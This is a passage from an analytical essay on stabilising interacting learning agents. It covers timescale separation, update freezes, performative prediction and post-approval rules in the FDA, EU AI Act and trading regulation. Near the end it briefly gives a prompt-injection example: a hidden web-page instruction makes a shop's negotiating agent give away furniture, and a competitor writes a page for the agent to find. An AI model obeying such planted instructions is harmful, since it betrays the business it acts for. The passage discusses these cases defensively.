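$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.002\,x_t.$$

The matcher's bias now swings about ten times as widely as the mismatcher's, so a suitable measure of distance from equilibrium is $\sqrt{x^2 + 100y^2}$. At every step it grows by a factor of

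$$\sqrt{1 + 0.2 \times 0.002} \approx 1.0002.$$

With slower learning, the pair takes about 11,500 steps instead of 117 to get ten times as far from equilibrium, but it still moves away. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves more generally that gradient learners with a fixed step size move away from equilibrium in games with two players and two strategies each.

The slower rate doesn't help more because the matcher's best reply jumps from always tails to always heads when the mismatcher's share of heads passes 50%, which is the equilibrium. If the mismatcher stays at 50.5% heads, the matcher keeps moving until it always shows heads, and if the mismatcher stays at 49.5%, the matcher ends up always showing tails.

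The difference in speed does limit how far the slow player strays from equilibrium. The matcher ends up alternating between always heads and always tails, the limits of its bias ($-1$ and 1). From then on, the mismatcher's bias stays within about 0.1 of its equilibrium value of zero, because the matcher reverses before the mismatcher can move much further. With equal coefficients, both players' biases would swing across almost the whole range.

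Now suppose the fast player uses a smoothed best reply, which leans towards the better coin by an amount that depends on how much better it is. For small biases, let that reply be $x \approx 2y$. The slow player's update becomes

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.002 \times 2y_t = 0.996\,y_t.$$

Its bias shrinks by 0.4% a step, or tenfold in about 575 steps, and the matcher's bias shrinks with it.

In this game, smoothing the fast player's reply does more to make the pair settle than slowing the other player down. If the mismatcher's coefficient goes back to 0.2, the pair still settles, and much sooner, even if the matcher's reply is always one step late.

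### Where different speeds make the difference

Leslie and Collins identified games in which players do need to learn at different speeds. They began with an algorithm in which all players learn at the same speed. Each player quickly estimates what its actions earn, then moves its policy more slowly towards a smoothed best reply. The algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games, and in games with any number of players who all receive the same reward. The players reach a smoothed equilibrium, which is close to an ordinary one if the smoothing is slight.

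But this algorithm can fail in Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, where a player scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. It can also fail in three-player matching pennies, where player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Leslie and Collins proved that the players' policies converge in both games if each player changes its policy on a different timescale.

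A calculation for the three-player game shows how large the differences must be. Suppose that near 50/50, each player's smoothed reply is $k$ times as biased as the policy of the player it responds to, and that player $i$ moves towards its reply at rate $r_i$. With very small steps, the standard test for stability shows that the players recover from a small disturbance if

$$(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2} + \frac{1}{r_3}\right) > 1 + k^3.$$

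If all three players learn at the same rate, the left side is 9, so they are stable only when $k$ is below 2. Their speeds must differ more when they react more sharply. At $k = 4$, they can settle if each learns about seven times as fast as the next. At $k = 10$, each must learn about 31 times as fast as the next, so the fastest learns more than 900 times as fast as the slowest. It doesn't matter which player is slowest, as Leslie and Collins also found in their proof.

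### Zero-sum games with changing states

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied Markov games between two players with exactly opposed interests, each seeing the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Both players followed estimated gradients, with some random exploration. For an error of at most $\epsilon$, the slow player's learning rate was proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\epsilon^6$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires the fast player to learn about 32,000 times as fast. Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to optimise these figures and expect others can improve them.

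Their guarantee covers the slow player's policies, and only on average over the whole run. A policy chosen at random from the slow player's run should do nearly as well against its worst opponent as an equilibrium policy would, but the last one might not. The fast player's policies have no such guarantee. In matching pennies, for example, the slow player could stay near 50/50 while the fast one kept swinging between extremes, so a safety inspector would need to know about both players' behavior.

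The players also have to agree in advance on who will learn slowly. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, object that this agreement is a hidden form of coordination. They instead have each agent learn at two speeds. It quickly updates its estimate of the payoff of its actions against the opponent's current behaviour, and more slowly updates its estimate of each state's value. Because the value estimates change slowly, the game in each state stays nearly fixed while the players adapt to one another. Neither player has to see the other's actions or even know that it has an opponent.

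The value estimates and the players' time-averaged policies converge to equilibrium, or near it, under conditions on the step sizes and on how easily play can reach every state. Sayin and colleagues confirmed this in simulated games, including one with five states and three actions in each.

In that game, the step sizes after $c$ visits to a state were $c^{-0.9}$ for the fast estimate and $c^{-1}$ for the slow one. The ratio of the slow step to the fast one goes to zero, but it is still a quarter after a million visits and would take $10^{20}$ visits to reach a hundredth. The estimates converged long before that, so a much smaller separation between the step sizes may work in practice than the theory suggests. This depends on the game, though, and the proof covers only two players whose interests are exactly opposed.

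### Teams of deep learning agents

Teammates who want the same outcome can still get in one another's way. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three agents each measure the same quantity imperfectly, and the team's answer is the average of their estimates. If all three react too weakly to their measurements, each tries to make up the whole team's shortfall, as if the other two would not change. Together they overshoot, and the error grows by a third each round.

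The error shrinks if one agent makes its full correction and the other two make only a tenth of theirs, but it shrinks at least as fast if all three make only a tenth. This team therefore needs smaller steps, but its agents don't need to learn at different speeds. In matching pennies, however, smaller steps alone don't stop gradient learners from circling.

Nekoei and colleagues then tested different learning rates on 12 simulated tasks, including warehouse work and battles in the video game StarCraft, with teams of 2 to 10 agents. At any time, one agent learned at a different rate from the rest, and the agents took turns being that one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.534 to 0.599 for agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and from 0.363 to 0.404 for Q-learners.

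These gains are modest, and some may come from extra tuning, because the new method has two learning rates and a switching period to choose, while ordinary independent learning has one rate. When both methods had the same budget of 50 trials to find good settings, the new Q-learners did better on seven of ten tasks, which suggests the benefit is real. However, the researchers measured how well the teams did their tasks, not whether their behaviour became easier to predict. They also did not prove that agents that switch speeds will converge.

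A developer that controls every learner can set their relative learning speeds precisely. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) studies a system with a long-term layer and a short-term layer, where each layer's updates affect what the other learns from. It proves that the average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, provided the designer calibrates the two learning rates to each other rather than just slowing one layer by an arbitrary amount.

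### Who would agree to be slow?

Rival companies have no such designer, and each may want the others to learn slowly. In matching pennies with the smoothed reply, the fast matcher wins about $2y^2$ points a round. If the slow mismatcher starts with a bias of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.002, it loses about 2.5 points in total before its bias disappears. With a coefficient ten times smaller, it loses about 25. Stability comes at the slow player's expense, and that player loses points again whenever something disturbs the equilibrium.

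*BL-WoLF* judges a learner by how little its opponent can take from it while it learns. By that standard, a company would be reckless to slow its agent's learning just because a rival promised that its own agent would learn faster. If both companies refuse to slow down, their agents will again learn at the same speed.

An agent can gain by being slower than its rival. In Brown and MacKay's pricing example, a slow seller and a fast one both earn more than they would if they set prices simultaneously, but their customers pay more. If the slow seller learned its price, the result would depend on its method. If it estimates the effect of a small price change while treating its rival's price as fixed, it will settle at the competitive price of 1. But if it tries each price long enough for the fast seller to respond, then keeps whichever earned most, it will settle at 1.5 and its rival at 1.25.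 Both outcomes are stable, so a regulator that required only stability would accept the higher prices.

Leslie and Collins suggest a way to assign learning speeds without communication. Each player draws a number $\rho$ at random between 0.5 and 1 and uses $n^{-\rho}$ as the step size for its policy at update $n$. Each player must also estimate its payoffs faster than it changes its policy. Two independent draws are almost certain to differ, so the ratio of the slower player's step size to the faster player's goes to zero. But if the draws are 0.75 and 0.76, the slower player still learns 87% as fast as the other after a million updates. A company that profits from being fast also has no reason to draw honestly.

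Players can also take turns learning slowly. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, proposed the rule "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning", known as WoLF ("win or learn fast"). A losing player needs to change, but a winning player should be cautious because its opponent will probably change soon.

Suppose a player in matching pennies uses a coefficient of 0.1 while its expected score is above zero and 0.2 while it is below. If both players follow this rule, they spiral towards equilibrium, getting about 60% closer each cycle. If only one follows it and the other always uses 0.2, they still get roughly 15% closer each cycle. So in this game, one company could stabilise the pair without its rival's help.

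The rule is harder to apply outside matching pennies. A player in that game knows that an equilibrium would give it a score of zero, but a seller in a real market usually doesn't know what it would earn in equilibrium, so it can't easily tell whether it is winning. Bowling and Veloso's 2001 paper supports convergence with experiments. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proves convergence for a restricted class of repeated games when all the players use the method, and tests the method on a wider range of games.

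The slow party could also be someone who isn't competing. A marketplace operator might change its fees once a month while the sellers' programs adjust prices every hour. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents that must keep their costs under a limit. The agents learn at every step, while a shared multiplier, which determines how much weight they give to costs, changes only once per episode. They estimate rewards and costs separately and don't use the multiplier to update either estimate, so the estimates converge however the multiplier moves. The multiplier needs to change more slowly only so that the agents' policies can settle between changes.

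This design makes it less important to get the speeds right. But a slow marketplace operator wouldn't stop the sellers from adapting to one another between fee changes. If their prices cycled while the fees stayed fixed, the operator would have no stable response to learn from.

### Checking how fast an agent learns

An inspector can't judge how fast an agent learns from its learning rate alone. An agent that makes a hundred small updates an hour may change more than one that makes a single large update. The same update can also have very different effects on behaviour. A daily check of the agent's responses to fixed situations would be a better measure.

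Inspectors would need that information from both companies, because the ratio between the two agents' learning speeds is what matters. They would also need to know how long the fast agent takes to settle. The Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations took the equivalent of about eight years, though both were learning, and one might settle sooner against a fixed partner. Even so, an agent that changes once a month may change far too often to count as slow.

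Limiting the learning rate of an agent based on a language model would not slow its in-context adaptation. To make such an agent adapt slowly, a company would also have to restrict what the agent remembers and how much it responds to what it reads.

### More than two speeds

With only two learning speeds, many agents in a large group still learn at the same rate. If 500 bidding programs learn fast and 500 learn slowly, each fast program has 499 others changing as quickly as it does. The slow programs may barely change while the fast ones learn, but the fast ones may still never settle because they keep adapting to one another.

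Leslie and Collins avoid this by giving every agent its own learning speed. The fastest settles first, then the next fastest, and so on. This becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If each of ten agents learns ten times as fast as the next, the fastest learns a billion times as fast as the slowest. A change that takes the fastest one second would take the slowest about 32 years.

Each intermediate player must also have a unique policy to settle on, given the policies of the slower ones. Leslie and Collins show that this condition holds in matching pennies with any number of players, because each player responds to only one other. It generally fails in games where three or more players share the same reward, since the fast players may have several good ways to coordinate. Their proof for such games works when all players learn at the same speed, but they have no equivalent proof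 for different speeds. Making some players learn more slowly could therefore remove a guarantee that a team already had.

### Slow compared with what?

An agent can learn slowly compared with how often it acts without learning more slowly than other agents. Suppose a regulator allows every bidding program to update only once a day, after thousands of auctions. Each program has plenty of data about its rivals' current policies, which reduces the noise in its updates, but all the programs still change together every night.

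Galla and Farmer describe their model as an approximation of this situation, in which players change their policies slowly compared with how often they play. Chaos was still common in their random games. A daily limit wouldn't make any program's rivals look fixed, but it could still be useful because it would give engineers more time to test each new set of policies.

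## Freezing updates after approval

A daily limit on updates gives engineers only a few hours to test each new set of policies. Under a freeze, developers stop the updates altogether, permanently or until someone has tested and approved the next version. The protection this provides depends on which parts they freeze and what the surrounding agents continue to do.

### What a freeze can cover

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent based on a language model to negotiate with customers. Freezing the model's weights keeps the model unchanged after approval, but the agent's notes on past negotiations can still change how it acts.

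The shop could also freeze the agent's memory by starting every negotiation with the same notes, so that one customer's successful trick can't change how the agent treats the next customer. But the agent can still change its behaviour during a single long conversation.

Freezing the prompts and tools stops the shop's own staff from changing the agent by rewording an instruction or connecting it to a new payment system. But what the tools return can still change. A web search for competitors' prices gives new results every day, and a competitor could write a page specifically for the agent to find.

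Even with all three frozen, the customers can learn. If the agent gives a 10% discount to anyone who asks three times, word will spread, and soon most customers will ask three times. The agent's policy is the same as on the day of the test, but the shop earns less. Trivedi and colleagues note that people and institutions take weeks, months or years to adapt, whereas AI developers can change a system's policy in days. A test of a frozen agent may therefore stay useful for longer if the agent interacts with people than if it interacts with other companies' agents.

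A freeze keeps the whole set of tested policies in place only if it covers every interacting agent. A company can arrange that in its own warehouse, but nobody can on the open internet. Such a freeze also preserves any faults the test missed. Three internet networks with circular preferences would keep cycling despite the freeze, because their rules were already fixed.

### Learning in frozen phases

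A temporary freeze can also help agents learn. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divided time into "exploration phases" and made all the agents hold their policies during each one:

1. Throughout a phase, every agent follows one baseline policy, but occasionally tries a random action.
2. Each agent uses Q-learning to estimate how good its actions are. Nobody's policy is changing, so the environment is stationary and the single-agent theory applies.
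3. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if it is close to the best reply. Otherwise it switches to a near-best reply, except that with a fixed probability, called inertia, it keeps the old policy anyway.

Inertia matters because two doorway robots that always switch together can keep alternating between both waiting and both going. With an inertia of 50%, there is a 50% chance that exactly one switches, and they settle with one waiting and the other going. Otherwise, they have the same chance after the next phase. If they learn without error, they have a 97% chance of settling within five phases.

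The method works in weakly acyclic games, where agents starting from any set of deterministic policies can reach an equilibrium by switching, one at a time, to a best reply that improves on their current policy. These games include teams with a shared goal and potential games such as the doorway. Matching pennies isn't weakly acyclic, because it has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Arslan and Yüksel proved that if the phases are long enough and the agents experiment rarely enough, the agents will eventually be in equilibrium with a probability as close to 100% as the designer likes.

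They tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player sees an unreliable signal of whether both cooperated in the previous round. When policies were frozen for phases of only 10 rounds, the players reacted to noise, and their policies were in equilibrium only 26% of the time. This rose to 93% with phases of 100 rounds and 99% with 1,000.

This game has two equilibria. In one, the players cooperate whenever the signal suggests that both cooperated before, and in the other they always betray each other. Reaching either one counts as a success in the percentages, so a safety inspector would also need to know which one the players had reached.

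The agents don't have to see one another's actions or know that other agents exist, but they have to change policies at agreed times. Rival companies may not agree on such a schedule. In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) removed this requirement by letting each agent choose its own phases, within limits on how much the lengths can differ. They proved that the agents still reach equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games, given suitable settings.

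Without a shared schedule, a partner may change its policy in the middle of an agent's phase, so the agent has to discount old data quickly. If an agent weights 1,000 observations equally and its partner changes policy after the first 900, 90% of the final average still reflects the old policy. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, those 900 observations would have a weight of only about 0.6%. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore use constant learning rates. They also rely on inertia, which creates periods when no agent changes its policy.

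### Retraining as slow learning

Most companies that freeze a model eventually retrain it on newer data and freeze it again. Together, the company and its model learn slowly, like the shops that refit their forecasts each month. If the model affects the data it will next train on, repeated retraining can make it settle, cycle or diverge, as faster learning can.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it settles. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the model's loss, or error, on a data point $Z$. Each retraining finds the best model for the data that the last model produced:

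$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Three constants determine whether this is certain to converge:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$ units on average.
- $\beta$ measures smoothness. If a data point or the parameters move by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$.
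- $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high $\gamma$ means that a small change in slope barely moves that point.

A change of size $d$ in the model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. This changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, which moves the best model by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Differences therefore shrink with every retraining if

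$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and the models converge to a single stable one, which retraining would leave unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple rule that shows what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of $\theta$ hundred units and buys advertising in proportion to the forecast, so that actual sales are $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ hundred units. If the shop measures error by the squared difference, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 1. Each retraining sets the next forecast to the latest sales. The table starts from a forecast of zero.

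| Number of retrainings | Forecast in units if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Forecast in units if $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 220 |
| 3 | 175 | 364 |
| 4 | 188 | 537 |
| 10 | 199.8 | 2,596 |

At a sensitivity of 0.5, the forecast settles at 200 units, and the shop sells 200. At 1.2, the forecast keeps rising, as the booksellers' prices did, until the shop runs out of customers or money.

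A longer freeze doesn't make an unstable loop stable, because the stability condition doesn't include the time between retrainings. A shop that retrains once a year instead of once a week goes through the same sequence of forecasts more slowly, which gives its staff longer to notice the problem.

Retraining may still converge when the sensitivity is above the threshold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, concludes only that convergence isn't guaranteed in that case. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition is also looser when some of the data don't respond to the model. If at least 40% of the shop's data didn't respond, the factor of 1.2 would fall to 0.72 or less and the forecasts would settle.

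Retraining can converge on a bad result. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The new data then seem to confirm the prediction, so retraining could leave the model unchanged forever, at the borrower's expense.

### Several models that move the same data

In other cases, a forecast makes itself less accurate, as when an app predicts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road. Suppose the outcome is $1 - 1.2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the forecast. Starting from zero, full retraining gives forecasts of 1, $-0.2$, 1.24 and $-0.49$, and the swings keep growing. If each retraining moves the forecast only halfway to its new value, the forecasts are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and they settle. Smaller updates stop this kind of overshooting, but they would only have slowed the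 shop's runaway forecast.

When there are several forecasters, their separate updates add up. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied agents that all predict the same outcome and all push it away from their predictions, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they are trying to forecast. Each agent has some influence on the outcome, measured, for example, by the size of its fund. In each round, the agents adjust their models in small steps instead of retraining fully.

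Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, the agents converge to the best joint set of models if their learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, the system can become chaotic once the agents' total influence exceeds a certain level. Adding enough agents takes the total past that level, however small the learning rate is.

In the simulation, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the agents' shared model, and its stable value is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, the model moved chaotically. One can calculate from the simulation's equations that, at the same learning rate, the stable value stops attracting nearby models once total influence passes about 8.5. If each fund has an influence of 1, at most eight funds can settle. For the model to settle at a total influence of 14, the learning rate would have to be below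 about 0.032.

The proof of chaos covers agents that start with the same model and use the same learning rate, so their models change identically. It therefore applies equally to a single agent with enough influence. The result depends on how strongly the data react to all the updates combined, and having many separate learners is one way to strengthen that reaction.

### Limiting the size and timing of updates

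Hammond and colleagues propose limiting how much and how often agents can update, and either synchronising or desynchronising their updates. Judging by the examples above, limiting the size of updates could prevent overshooting, but a limit that works for eight funds may fail when a ninth arrives. Limiting their frequency would give people more time to test and react.

Synchronised and staggered updates have different advantages. If 20 companies all update on the first of the month, each can learn in a stationary environment until the next update, and testers have one new combination to examine each month. If the companies spread their updates evenly over the month, a new combination appears every day and a half. But each company then responds to partners that aren't changing, which prevents the simultaneous switching that keeps two doorway robots from coordinating. Arslan and Yüksel's method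 combines the two approaches, because all the agents may change on the same date but inertia usually keeps some of them from doing so.

### What regulators allow after approval

Regulators already have rules for products that change after approval. In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under FDA guidance, a plan for an AI device should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain software that detects strokes whenever hospitals adopt a new scanner, provided that each version passes a set test. The plan can include automatic updates, so the FDA doesn't require a complete freeze.

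The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Its definition of an AI system covers systems whether or not they adapt after deployment. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This requirement fits the bank's loans better than two sellers that learn from each other's prices. But the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

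These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Since 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has held trading firms to stricter testing rules. A firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The tests must show that the algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading and will still work when markets are under stress. The firm must also release the algorithm within preset limits, such as a maximum number of orders, and record who made and approved each material change.

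A rule that applies only to substantial updates works well for software that changes in occasional large steps. A learning program could reach a new trading strategy through small updates that never count as substantial, unless the firm compares each version with the last one it tested rather than with yesterday's.

These rules mainly cover one company's product at a time. Two firms could each follow an approved plan and still create a combination of products that nobody has tested. The requirement to analyse interactions with other AI systems comes closest to addressing this, but it applies after deployment.

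### The case for learning in use

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument applies to agents that operate in a world too complex to master during training and that still receive a trustworthy measure of their performance, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. It doesn't apply to a program that plays checkers perfectly, because such a program has nothing left to learn.

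The paper gives four reasons why a fixed policy goes out of date: the agent's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings change for other reasons, people's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. It argues that a thoroughly tested fixed policy is not safer, because it will either degrade or need people to step in, and both carry risks. In the paper's experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a fixed policy eventually fails while a continual learner copes.

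They also cite commercial results. Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and picked up passengers sooner.

These are good reasons not to freeze a policy forever. But the commercial figures measure performance, not safety, and they don't separate the benefit of continuing to learn from the benefit of better training. To separate them, researchers would need to compare each system with a copy frozen after the same training. The pendulum is also an easy case for adaptation, because rust doesn't respond to the controller's policy. An adaptive controller with a small, fully tested range of settings might handle the rust.

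The argument is weakest when it is applied to several agents at once. If rival sellers' programs all keep learning because their markets keep changing, that learning becomes one of the reasons the markets change. Behdin and colleagues list markets that respond to trading programs as an example of the first kind of change, but they consider only what a single developer should do and don't address what happens when every developer does it.

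Behdin and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing after deployment and have a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Both safeguards would also suit a system with temporary freezes. The main remaining disagreement is over who decides when to update. Behdin and colleagues want the agent to decide, since people may not know the best time. In a shared environment, though, if people choose the date, others can prepare for it and test the new combination.

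### Exploited policies and late repairs

A frozen policy also gives opponents a fixed target, as Littman's frozen soccer player did. Perdomo and colleagues mention fraud detection, where criminals study the current system and adapt to evade it. A long freeze gives them more time to profit from what they find.

How much a frozen agent can lose depends on its policy. In matching pennies, a player frozen at 55% heads loses on average at most 0.1 points a round, or 100 points over 1,000 rounds, even to an opponent that knows its policy. A player frozen at 50% loses nothing on average. Developers can therefore look for policies that do reasonably well against any opponent, and set the length of the freeze by how much loss they can accept. Continuing to learn isn't a complete defence either, because an opponent can teach a learner bad habits. If the shop's agent learned from its sales, customers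 could refuse every first offer until the agent lowered its opening price.

Security flaws are a more urgent problem. If someone discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page can make the shop's agent give away furniture, the shop shouldn't have to wait three months for the next approved version. An approval scheme needs a faster route for repairs, the simplest of which only disable something. The shop could immediately switch off web search, or stop the agent and let staff negotiate, and test a proper repair later.

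Even an emergency repair can make things worse, as Knight Capital's did. Going back to an older approved version is also risky, because engineers tested it with partners that may have changed since. If thousands of copies need the same repair, the operator can install it on a few first and watch how they interact with the rest, unless the flaw is so dangerous that every copy has to stop immediately.
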